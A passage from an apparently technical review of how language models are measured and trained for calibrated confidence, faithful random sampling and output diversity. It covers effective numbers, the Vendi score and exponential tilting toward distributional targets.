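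*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes measuring how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In this example the distance is at most 0.001. Unfortunately, *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating it exactly is NP-hard in general, and that estimating it takes a number of samples that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs. A practical substitute is the smooth calibration error,

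$$\max_w\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\,w(c)\,(y-c)\,]\bigr|,$$

where $w$ is any function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than $c$ does. If $w$ could jump, the formula would give the ECE. Limiting its slope means that tiny changes in confidence have only tiny effects.

These difficulties matter most for confidence calculated from token probabilities. Language models mostly use round numbers when they state their confidence in words, so a tester can often group answers by the exact figure instead of using bins.

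### What post-training does to confidence

In 2023, OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Later work has narrowed down which kinds of training cause this.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence from repeated samples instead of asking models to state it. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its share is 70%. This calibration is a property of the sampling distribution, so a single answer isn't enough to measure even the confidence.

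Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models, regardless of size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

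The training objectives explain the difference. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and gives the more common one 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Lowering the more common answer's share to 60% reduces the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibration. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, the model averages 0.54 points per question at a share of 70% and 0.60 at a share of 100%. This training therefore pushes it to give the same answer every time, with an apparent confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

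*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning gave calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO produced overconfidence. Another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration and kept the performance gains. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks also encourage overconfidence by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing.

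### How reasoning affects confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model can learn to be calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. It can't do this on a hard maths problem, because it has to work out the answer first. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed miscalibrated on maths, but they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers.

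In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for the probability that their answers to six sets of questions were right. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended on the difficulty of the questions. In one set, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. A single figure for overconfidence therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model.

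On the same task, the five models marketed as reasoning models averaged an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The groups also differ in size and training, and the prompts told both to reason, so these results do not prove that reasoning caused the difference. The newest of the 11 models date from 2025.

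*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), however, proposes that longer reasoning raises a model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, because it makes the model's account more self-consistent. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues gave five older models newly generated reasoning problems. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points (20 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1), while people overestimated theirs by 4. Seeing a model's answer and stated confidence made people more accurate but raised their overconfidence by 7.6 points.

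In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) held more of these factors fixed by training copies of one seven-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems in three ways. They derived confidence from the token probabilities. In the copy trained by reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on the problems the model would fail, but confidence after reasoning was informative. Voting among only the most confident 10% of solutions raised this copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on worked solutions from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so a model whose confidence was always 30 points too high could still pass them perfectly.

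Developers can also train models directly for calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence errors without reducing its reasoning accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this training is harder when a model almost always states the same high confidence, because the model rarely tries other confidence levels that reinforcement learning could reward. Fine-tuning the model first on confidence targets drawn from its own repeated attempts improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

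### Fifteen distributions and two ways to sample

Sampling fidelity is easier to define, because the tester supplies the target. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random values from 15 standard probability distributions, including a coin with a 70% chance of landing on 1, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the bell curve. They collected 1,000 values in a single response and, separately, one value from each of 1,000 requests. A model passed on a distribution if a standard test found no significant difference from the target at the 1% level. A perfect sampler would pass all 15 tests about 86% of the time.

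| Model | Passes out of 15, all values in one response | Passes out of 15, one value per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 |

Most of these errors were large. A deviation of about 4 points is enough to fail the coin test, and in separate requests seven of the 11 models were about 30 points off, as far as a model that always answered 1. For the uniform distribution, GPT-4o's values were an average distance of 0.02 from the target when it generated them in one response and 0.16 when it generated them in separate requests. A model that always answered 0.5 would be 0.25 away.

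Adjusting the temperature did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried four temperatures with GPT-4o and Gemma, and only one of the resulting sets of separate requests passed. Temperature makes a model's output probabilities more or less even but never changes their order, so if 0 is more likely than 1, no temperature will make the model choose 1 most of the time. If a model gives 1 a probability of 99%, a temperature of about 5.4 would bring it down to 70%, but ordinary text becomes garbled at much lower temperatures.

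The errors carry over to practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, and to place the correct answer at random among four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put it in position C 54.6% of the time, so a student who knew no medicine could pass many exams by always choosing C. The researchers also asked for descriptions of people, specifying that 49.5% should be men. GPT-4o described men 75.0% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 2.8%. Adding a target share to the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to balance the lawyers.

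### Why a sequence can look balanced

As with the 30 survey answers written in one reply, a model that writes many values in one response can balance later ones against earlier ones. Suppose it answers "1" in 98% of separate requests for a flip of the 70% coin, so that 1,000 requests produce about 980 ones. If it instead writes 1,000 flips in a single response, a long run of ones looks unlike a 70% coin, which makes a zero more likely to come next. The response can end up with about 700 ones even though the model's first value is almost always "1".

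The values in such a sequence depend on each other, and the tests above do not check for that. A model that repeated seven ones and three zeros a hundred times would pass, even though its next value is predictable. The correction also weakens over long sequences. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 improved at first but deteriorated beyond about 1,000 values.

*Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) had earlier found that independent draws were usually closer to the target distribution than sequences were. Its prompts included up to ten examples drawn from the target, which gave even an independent draw some values to imitate. The study also used a lower temperature for sequences, so these settings may explain part of the result. In both studies, the two methods produced different results for the same model, so a tester should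 use the one that matches the requirement, such as sequences for a synthetic dataset written in long lists.

### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, compared what a model can recognise with what it can produce. They showed Llama-3.1-70B sets of 100 coin flips generated by a program and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given probability, and the model was usually right. They then had the model produce its own flips, one per request, and judged them in the same way. These flips seldom matched the coin the model was told to imitate, except when the probability was 0 or 1.

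Xiao and colleagues found that the size of the error depended on the prompt's wording. They tested 101 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the frequency of 1s was off by 25 percentage points on average. When it gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the best wording reduced the error to 12 points, of which chance accounts for about 3. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not help consistently. Their remedy, verbalized rejection sampling, has the model accept or reject values that a program proposes.

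A model can state a probability correctly but fail to sample at that rate, because the two tasks require different sampling distributions. "A fair coin lands on heads half the time" is always a correct answer, so a model can put nearly all its probability on that sentence. To act as a fair coin, the model must split its probability evenly between "heads" and "tails". Training that scores one answer at a time cannot teach it to do this, because if both answers receive the same reward, a model that always answers "heads" receives as much as one that gives each answer half the time.

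When a model reasons before answering, its final word is almost certain once it has written "I will choose tails", so any randomness has to come from the earlier tokens. A tester therefore can't learn much about how often the model chooses tails from the last token's probabilities, and has to repeat the whole request many times and count the answers.

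## Measuring and setting a minimum for diversity

A model asked for a fair coin flip should answer heads half the time. Nobody can say how probable each output should be when users ask for a story or a joke, but a requirement can still set a minimum for how much the outputs vary. Setting that minimum requires first deciding what makes two outputs different.

### Wordings, meanings and pairs

The simplest diversity measures count distinct wordings. One of them, n-gram diversity, divides the number of distinct short word sequences in a sample by the total number. It needs no judge, but it treats every paraphrase as something new. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. On creative-writing prompts, one version's stories became more varied in wording (the score on one measure rose from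 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in meaning (the average distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

Other measures count distinct meanings. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different names count as one, so renaming some of the characters Gemma calls Ben would not raise its score. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs applies this rule to sort ten answers to a prompt into classes.

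The classifier agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs (an appendix gives 71%). Its mistakes matter because each new answer joins the first class it appears to match. If the classifier wrongly matched one in five pairs of different answers, ten different answers would form only about 5.5 classes on average.

A third approach converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity over all pairs of answers. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. The average is easy to calculate and doesn't require sorting the answers, but a figure such as 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two reasonable answers to the same prompt usually are.

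### The effective number of outputs

Ecologists had a similar problem with species and solved it with effective numbers. The effective number of outputs is the number of equally likely outputs that would be as diverse as the actual distribution. If output $i$ has probability $p_i$, the two common versions are

$$N_1=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad N_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

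$N_1$ is calculated from entropy and $N_2$ from the chance that two samples match. Both equal 10 for ten equally likely outputs, but they can differ greatly when the distribution is uneven. Suppose a model names half of its characters Elara and divides the rest equally among 50 other names. Of the 51 names, $N_1$ counts the equivalent of 14.1 equally likely ones and $N_2$ only 3.9, because the chance of a match depends mostly on the most common name.

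As with the random PINs, a tester can estimate the sum in $N_2$ by counting matching pairs. Twenty answers form 190 pairs. If 19 of those pairs match, the estimated probability of a match is 10%, and the effective number is about 10. The earlier kind of requirement, such as capping the probability of a repeated name at 10%, is therefore the same as requiring $N_2$ to be at least 10. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, however. If the model had ten equally likely answers, chance would often produce estimates anywhere from 7 to 17.

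### The Vendi score

Both formulas treat two outputs as either the same or completely different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the entropy version to degrees of similarity. The tester fills an $n\times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair among $n$ outputs, from 0 to 1, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. These are never negative and sum to one, so they can take the place of probabilities:

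$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The score is 1 if all $n$ outputs are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. For two stories with a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, so the stories count as about 1.5 stories. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to a family of effective numbers, including the collision version.

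The Vendi score can detect variety that average similarity misses. Suppose stories have a male or female hero and a city or village setting, and two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One model writes all four combinations equally often. Another writes only about women in cities and men in villages, equally often. The average similarity is 0.5 for both models, but the Vendi score, in a large sample, is 2.8 for the first and 2 for the second.

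The score depends heavily on the similarity function. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that different ideas in response to the same prompt had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 on a common OpenAI embedding model, because they share a topic, a language and a style. Sixteen different ideas with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would have a Vendi score of 3.9 rather than 16. A requirement for "at least five effective outputs" therefore means little unless it specifies the similarity function.

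### How sample size changes the result

Small samples make most models look less diverse than they are. A tester with 20 stories can't find more than 20 plots. Even with larger samples, the entropy of the observed shares is too low by about $(r-1)/2n$ on average, where $r$ is the number of possible outputs. If a model uses 100 names equally often, 1,000 stories will give an $N_1$ of about 95.

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score also increases with sample size. On real photographs from ImageNet, the score was still rising at 20,000 images. That is about the practical limit for an exact calculation, because computing time generally grows with the cube of the sample size, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026).

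The collision version has the same bias if the tester compares each answer with itself. In the example with 20 answers, this would give 58 matches in 400 comparisons, for an effective number of 6.9. Leaving out the self-comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of a match at any sample size.

N-gram diversity has the opposite bias, because a larger sample repeats more word sequences. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 answers from a model with three from people. It averages over pairs of answers instead of using n-gram diversity, which would be useless for samples of such different sizes.

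No measure can detect variety far beyond the size of the sample. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) points out that a model can pass any test based on a finite sample by memorising a somewhat larger sample. For example, a model that picked at random from 1,000 fixed stories would produce no repeats in about 83% of samples of 20.

### Why nonsense looks diverse

A program that prints random letters would score well on every measure above. Davey and colleagues saw something similar when they tested 23 open-weight models in 13 languages. Only eight of the 253 pairs of models gave answers less alike than people's, and all eight included one of two very small models whose text often broke down into incoherent strings outside English.

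Zhang and colleagues score each new kind of answer for quality and give repeats zero. They also give later answers less weight, assuming that a user asks for another answer 80% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models they tested, 6.74 out of ten, but scored only 2.81 out of ten for usefulness. Gemma-2-2B had the highest usefulness score, 4.63, and gave 5.66 distinct answers. Larger models in the same families usually repeated themselves more. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, gave 3.20 distinct answers.

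Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, keep the two qualities separate. If $V$ is the set of valid answers to a prompt, validity is the probability that the model gives one of them, and diversity is the effective number of valid answers as a fraction of all valid answers:

$$\mathrm{Val}(p)=\sum_{y\in V}p(y),\qquad \mathrm{Div}(p)=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}.$$

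Here $\tilde p$ is the model's distribution after discarding invalid answers, and $H$ is its entropy. Suppose a user asks for a random US state. A model that says California half of the time and divides the rest equally among the other 49 states has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 0.28. A model that prints gibberish 99% of the time and otherwise picks a state uniformly at random has a diversity of 1 and a validity of 0.01. The first model would pass a test of validity alone and the second would pass a test of diversity alone, so a minimum for diversity has to come with a minimum for validity. A per-output check can enforce the minimum for validity.

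### Repetition within and between models

The best-known measurement of repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and reports results for 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

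In the study, random pairs of responses from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, though the study says this is not a matched baseline. Those pairs mostly answer different requests, so almost any set of answers to one request would look repetitive by comparison. Different ideas on one prompt already score about 0.7, so the lower end of the range between models is weak evidence of convergence. The figures above 0.8 within models are stronger evidence.

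Davey and colleagues provide a better baseline by comparing models and people on the same 390 prompts. Two answers from the same model had an average embedding similarity of 0.857, two from different models 0.750 and two from different people 0.657. The gap between same-model answers and human ones also appeared in all 13 languages when similarity was measured by overlap in four-character sequences. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting them all to 500 characters barely changed the gap. In Basque, however, answers from different people were more alike than answers from different models.

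Diversity within a model and diversity across models are separate properties. The two models from earlier, one always writing Ben and the other Sam, each have an effective number of 1, but readers who use both will meet two names. If every model picks evenly from the same ten names, each has an effective number of 10, and adding more models adds no names. For $M$ equally popular models, the average similarity between the answers that two random users receive is

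$$\frac1M\,s_{\text{within}}+\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)s_{\text{between}}.$$

With Davey and colleagues' averages, this value is 0.771 for five models and never falls below 0.750 however many are added, so more models of this kind would not make the answers as varied as people's. A developer can test and enforce a minimum for diversity within its own model, but a minimum across models also requires samples from competitors' models.

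*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that repetition within models is getting worse, while models are becoming less like each other in many respects. Embeddings of whole responses do not capture this change because they miss many differences in expression and specific content.

### What a million poems reveal

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write 1.1 million poems, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one of the Ministral models used it in 65%. Other habits were specific to one model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

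The most common 1% of each model's content words made up 46% to 62% of all word occurrences, counting a word once per poem. The figure for a collection of published human poems was 25%, but some of the gap arises because that collection has only 1,442 poems. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and tends to cover a larger share of the text.

The models also had large rhyming vocabularies but relied heavily on a small part of them. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words and used at least 9,817 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models could use more varied rhymes but tend not to.

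How diverse a model's poems look depends on how many are sampled. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A word that appears in one poem in 10,000 has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a sample of 20, but will appear about seven times in 70,000. A tester who reads only 20 poems therefore sees mostly stock words and misses thousands of rare ones that appear in the full set.

A model could meet a minimum number of distinct words by writing more poems. An effective number based on collisions would stay about the same, and it is closer to what readers notice, since most see only a few poems. The rare words show that the model has variety that better training or prompting could bring out, although some are mistakes, such as "unrelentless" and word fragments.

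### Where post-training removes diversity

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning) but on different data. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

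| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The example answers used in training seem to explain much of the difference. Think was trained on reasoning written by only two models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Both ended up with a Vendi score of about 1.8, compared with 3.4 for the base model. Making Think answer without reasoning first did not restore its diversity.

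Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On maths problems 57% to 64% remained, but on two coding tests only 38% and less than 10% did. The remaining loss matters in practice because a vote among 16 answers helps only if the answers differ. On grade-school maths, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4, though Think was already right 93% of the time.

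Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the preferences already exist in the base model. Given a plain prompt for a metaphor about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors were about a river. They also fine-tuned the model on examples that included one comparing time to a sandwich, but it still favored rivers. The model began using an implausible metaphor only when the examples included five to seven copies of it.

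These experiments covered five topics and used small models, but their results are consistent with those for Olmo 3. If post-training mainly makes a model always respond as an assistant, it will bring out whatever the base model already associates with assistants. Broader training data could then slow the loss of diversity without preventing it, which would explain why Think and Instruct lost diversity at different stages but finished at nearly the same level.

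### Order and shape calibration

Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities of individual tokens and found two faults across 14 models. The first is poor order calibration, which means the model does not reliably rank valid next tokens above invalid ones. Many sampling methods keep only the most likely tokens. If valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, any cut-off either discards valid tokens or keeps invalid ones.

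To measure this for open-ended text, they extended a partial answer with each candidate token, let the model finish it, and had another model judge the result. Allowing only valid tokens for the first two steps of an answer raised the average semantic diversity from 0.25 to 0.40, while the best standard cut-off reached 0.33. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better than smaller ones.

The other fault is poor shape calibration, where the model gives most of the probability to a few valid tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid ones. Raising the temperature moves probability into the tail, but much of it goes to invalid tokens. In a task to name a random US state, a cut-off based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones in this task, and the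 shape alone caused the repetition.

Small losses at each token compound over a text. Suppose that at $m$ positions any precise cut-off has to discard a constant fraction of the valid continuations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if at least $1-\delta$ of the outputs are valid, the share of valid texts that the model can still reach is at most

$$(1-\delta)^{-C}e^{-cm}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $C$. If each of 50 positions lost 10% of the valid continuations, for example, only 0.5% of the valid texts would remain.

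They prove a similar result for shape. Suppose every valid token ranks above every invalid one, probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and $m$ positions offer a choice of valid tokens. Diversity is then at most $e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$ at any temperature that keeps validity at or above $1-\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, $c(\epsilon)$ approaches $\ln 2$, so in the limit of perfect validity each choice at least halves diversity.

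The effect is large even with a less strict requirement. Suppose each position has two valid tokens and the model picks a valid token 99% of the time. Under the assumed shape, each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it, so the two valid tokens split about 91 to 9, which gives an effective 1.36 choices out of 2. After ten positions, 90% of the texts are valid, but the effective number of valid texts is about 21 out of 1,024, a diversity of 2%. Real token probabilities only roughly follow this shape, but in tests with random digits the trade-off became steeper as sequences grew longer.

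### Choosing the minimum

A developer could set the minimum by comparing the model with human writers, the base model or the full set of valid answers. Human writers are the natural standard for creative work. The comparison should be with a group of people, because one person asked repeatedly for the best car will keep giving the same answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight people from their own institution and treated the result as a rough lower bound on human diversity. Current models are still less diverse than people in some areas. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that frontier models prompted for diversity produced teaching content that was 27% more homogeneous than human-written content by embedding similarity, and 66% more homogeneous by overlap in wording. But human answers are expensive to collect, and they can be less varied than models' answers, as in Basque.

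The base model is an easier standard to use, since the developer already has it and can sample from it without limit. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions and found that the base models were consistently the most diverse. The floor for a post-trained model could be, for example, 80% of its base model's effective number. But some of the base model's diversity comes from errors, so the comparison should cover only valid answers and use the same number of them from each model. The base model's diversity also depends on the prompt. For metaphors, starting its response with "Sure! Happy to help." would give a much lower floor than using a plain prompt.

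When someone can list every valid answer, as with US states, that list is the clearest standard for diversity. A minimum diversity of 0.8 then means an effective 40 states out of 50. This standard treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which is reasonable for a random state but not for a film recommendation. Nobody can list all valid stories, so *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes an automatic measure, requiring no additional human labels, of how much of the valid answer space a set of outputs covers.

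The minimum also has to depend on the task. A maths problem with one answer needs no variety in the answer, and Zhang and colleagues note that medical and legal uses need consistency. Even for car recommendations, some users may prefer the same advice every time. A single minimum for all prompts would push a model to vary answers that should stay the same.

Testing whether a model meets a minimum takes more outputs than the example with 20 answers suggests. Suppose the minimum is an effective number of 10 and the model's true effective number is 20. A tester who compares pairs that share no outputs needs about 240 pairs, or 480 outputs, to give this model a 90% chance of passing while limiting the chance of passing a model below the minimum to 5%. If the true number is 12, the test needs about 5,200 outputs. Comparing every output with every other output reduces these numbers, by an amount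 that depends on how evenly the model spreads its answers.

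## Training a model to meet a distributional target

Suppose a developer wants Gemma to make half of its lawyers female, and trains it by reinforcement learning. This method samples outputs, gives each one a score called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The aim is the highest possible average reward,

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

If a model is trained only to maximize its average reward, and each output's reward is fixed, no choice of rewards makes a 50% share of female lawyers the only optimum. The average can't exceed the highest reward, so the best model produces only top-scoring outputs. If stories with a female lawyer earn 1 and the others earn 0, the best model never writes about a male lawyer. If both earn 1, every share of female lawyers gives the same average reward.

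Training can also change the relative probabilities of outputs that earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained models often collapse onto a few outcomes even when many others earn the same or nearly the same reward. A simplified model, in which each output has its own adjustable score, shows why. One training step raises the score of output $x$ in proportion to $p(x)$ times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the model gives 60% and 20% of the time, and the model is wrong the other 20%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. The scores of the two correct answers then rise in proportion to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which increases the more common answer's lead. The paper's remedy,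 inverse probability scaling, counteracts this advantage.

### The closest model that meets a target

A better approach starts from the original model $p_0$ and looks for the distribution closest to it in KL divergence among those with the required average, $\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)]=h^*$. The standard method for such problems adds each condition to the objective with a multiplier:

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}-\alpha\Bigl(\sum_x p(x)h(x)-h^*\Bigr)-\nu\Bigl(\sum_x p(x)-1\Bigr).$$

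At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ is zero, so $\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}+1-\alpha h(x)-\nu=0$. Rearranging gives

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{\alpha h(x)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exponential tilting: each output's probability is multiplied by a weight that depends only on its attribute, and the results are rescaled.

For the lawyers, let $h$ be 1 for a female character and 0 for a male one. Reaching 50% requires $0.18\,e^{\alpha}=0.82$, so $e^\alpha$ is 4.56 and $\alpha$ is about 1.52. Rescaling then gives the same factors as before, 2.8 for women and 0.61 for men. The KL divergence is also unchanged at about 0.26 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), the lowest possible for any distribution with 50% female lawyers.

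The tilt changes nothing within each group. If one in ten of the female lawyers finds a lost puppy, one in ten still does afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues use an identity that gives the price of any unnecessary change. If $c$ is another distribution that meets the target and $p$ is the tilt, then

$$D_{KL}(c\,\|\,p_0)=D_{KL}(c\,\|\,p)+D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

If a model reached 50% but had every female lawyer find a puppy, its KL divergence would rise by 0.5 ln 10, or 1.15 nats, to a total of 1.41 nats. For the same reason, tilting on gender doesn't make the stories more varied or remove their stereotypes.

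A program could weight each story without looking at any others, but the right weight depends on the original share of women. A weight of 1.52 would raise the share of female lawyers from 30% to 66%, and the same weight would raise the share of female nurses from 82% to 95%. Each profession therefore needs its own weight, which someone has to estimate from many samples.

Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses the same multiplier argument to show that the optimum is the original model tilted by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for each female lawyer, a $\beta$ of 0.66 would give 50% women, but a $\beta$ of 0.1 would give 99.98%. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026)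 extends this view to other common training methods, each of which trains the model towards some target distribution, even if the developer hasn't worked out what it is.

### Training on reweighted samples

The formula for the tilt doesn't provide a way to sample from it. It assigns a weight to a finished story, while a language model has to choose the first token before it knows how the story will turn out. Khalifa and colleagues introduced a way to train a model that approximates the tilt. It has four steps:

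1. Draw a large sample from the original model and score each text's features.
2. Weight each text by $e^{\alpha h(x)}$, calculate the weighted average of the features, and adjust $\alpha$ until this average is close to the target.
3. Generate new texts and train the model to imitate them, giving each text more influence the more the tilt favours it over the model that generated it.
4. Whenever the trained model becomes closer to the tilt than the model generating the texts, use it to generate the next ones.

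The fourth step matters most for rare features. If only 1% of the original model's biographies are about scientists, it produces few examples to imitate, and a partly trained model produces more.

"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after fine-tuning it to write biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were of women. Training towards a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. In another run, which also required every subject to be an artist, the share of women reached 36.6% and the share of artists rose from 11.4% to 88.6%. When every subject had to be a scientist instead, 28.8% were women and 74.7% were scientists.

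Part of the shortfall may come from the second step. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting the weight once the squared error was below 0.01, so they could have accepted a weight that set the target at only 40% women.

An experiment on very positive texts tested what happens if training maximises the tilted probability instead of matching it. It used the probability under the tilt, before rescaling, as an ordinary reward. All 10,000 sampled texts were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. Calculating the target distribution correctly therefore doesn't help if training pushes the model towards only the target's most likely output.

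### CGM-relax and CGM-reward

Smith and colleagues propose two training losses, which they call CGM-relax and CGM-reward (CGM stands for "calibrating generative models"). CGM-relax penalises the gap from the target directly:

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)]-h^*\bigr)^2+\lambda\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

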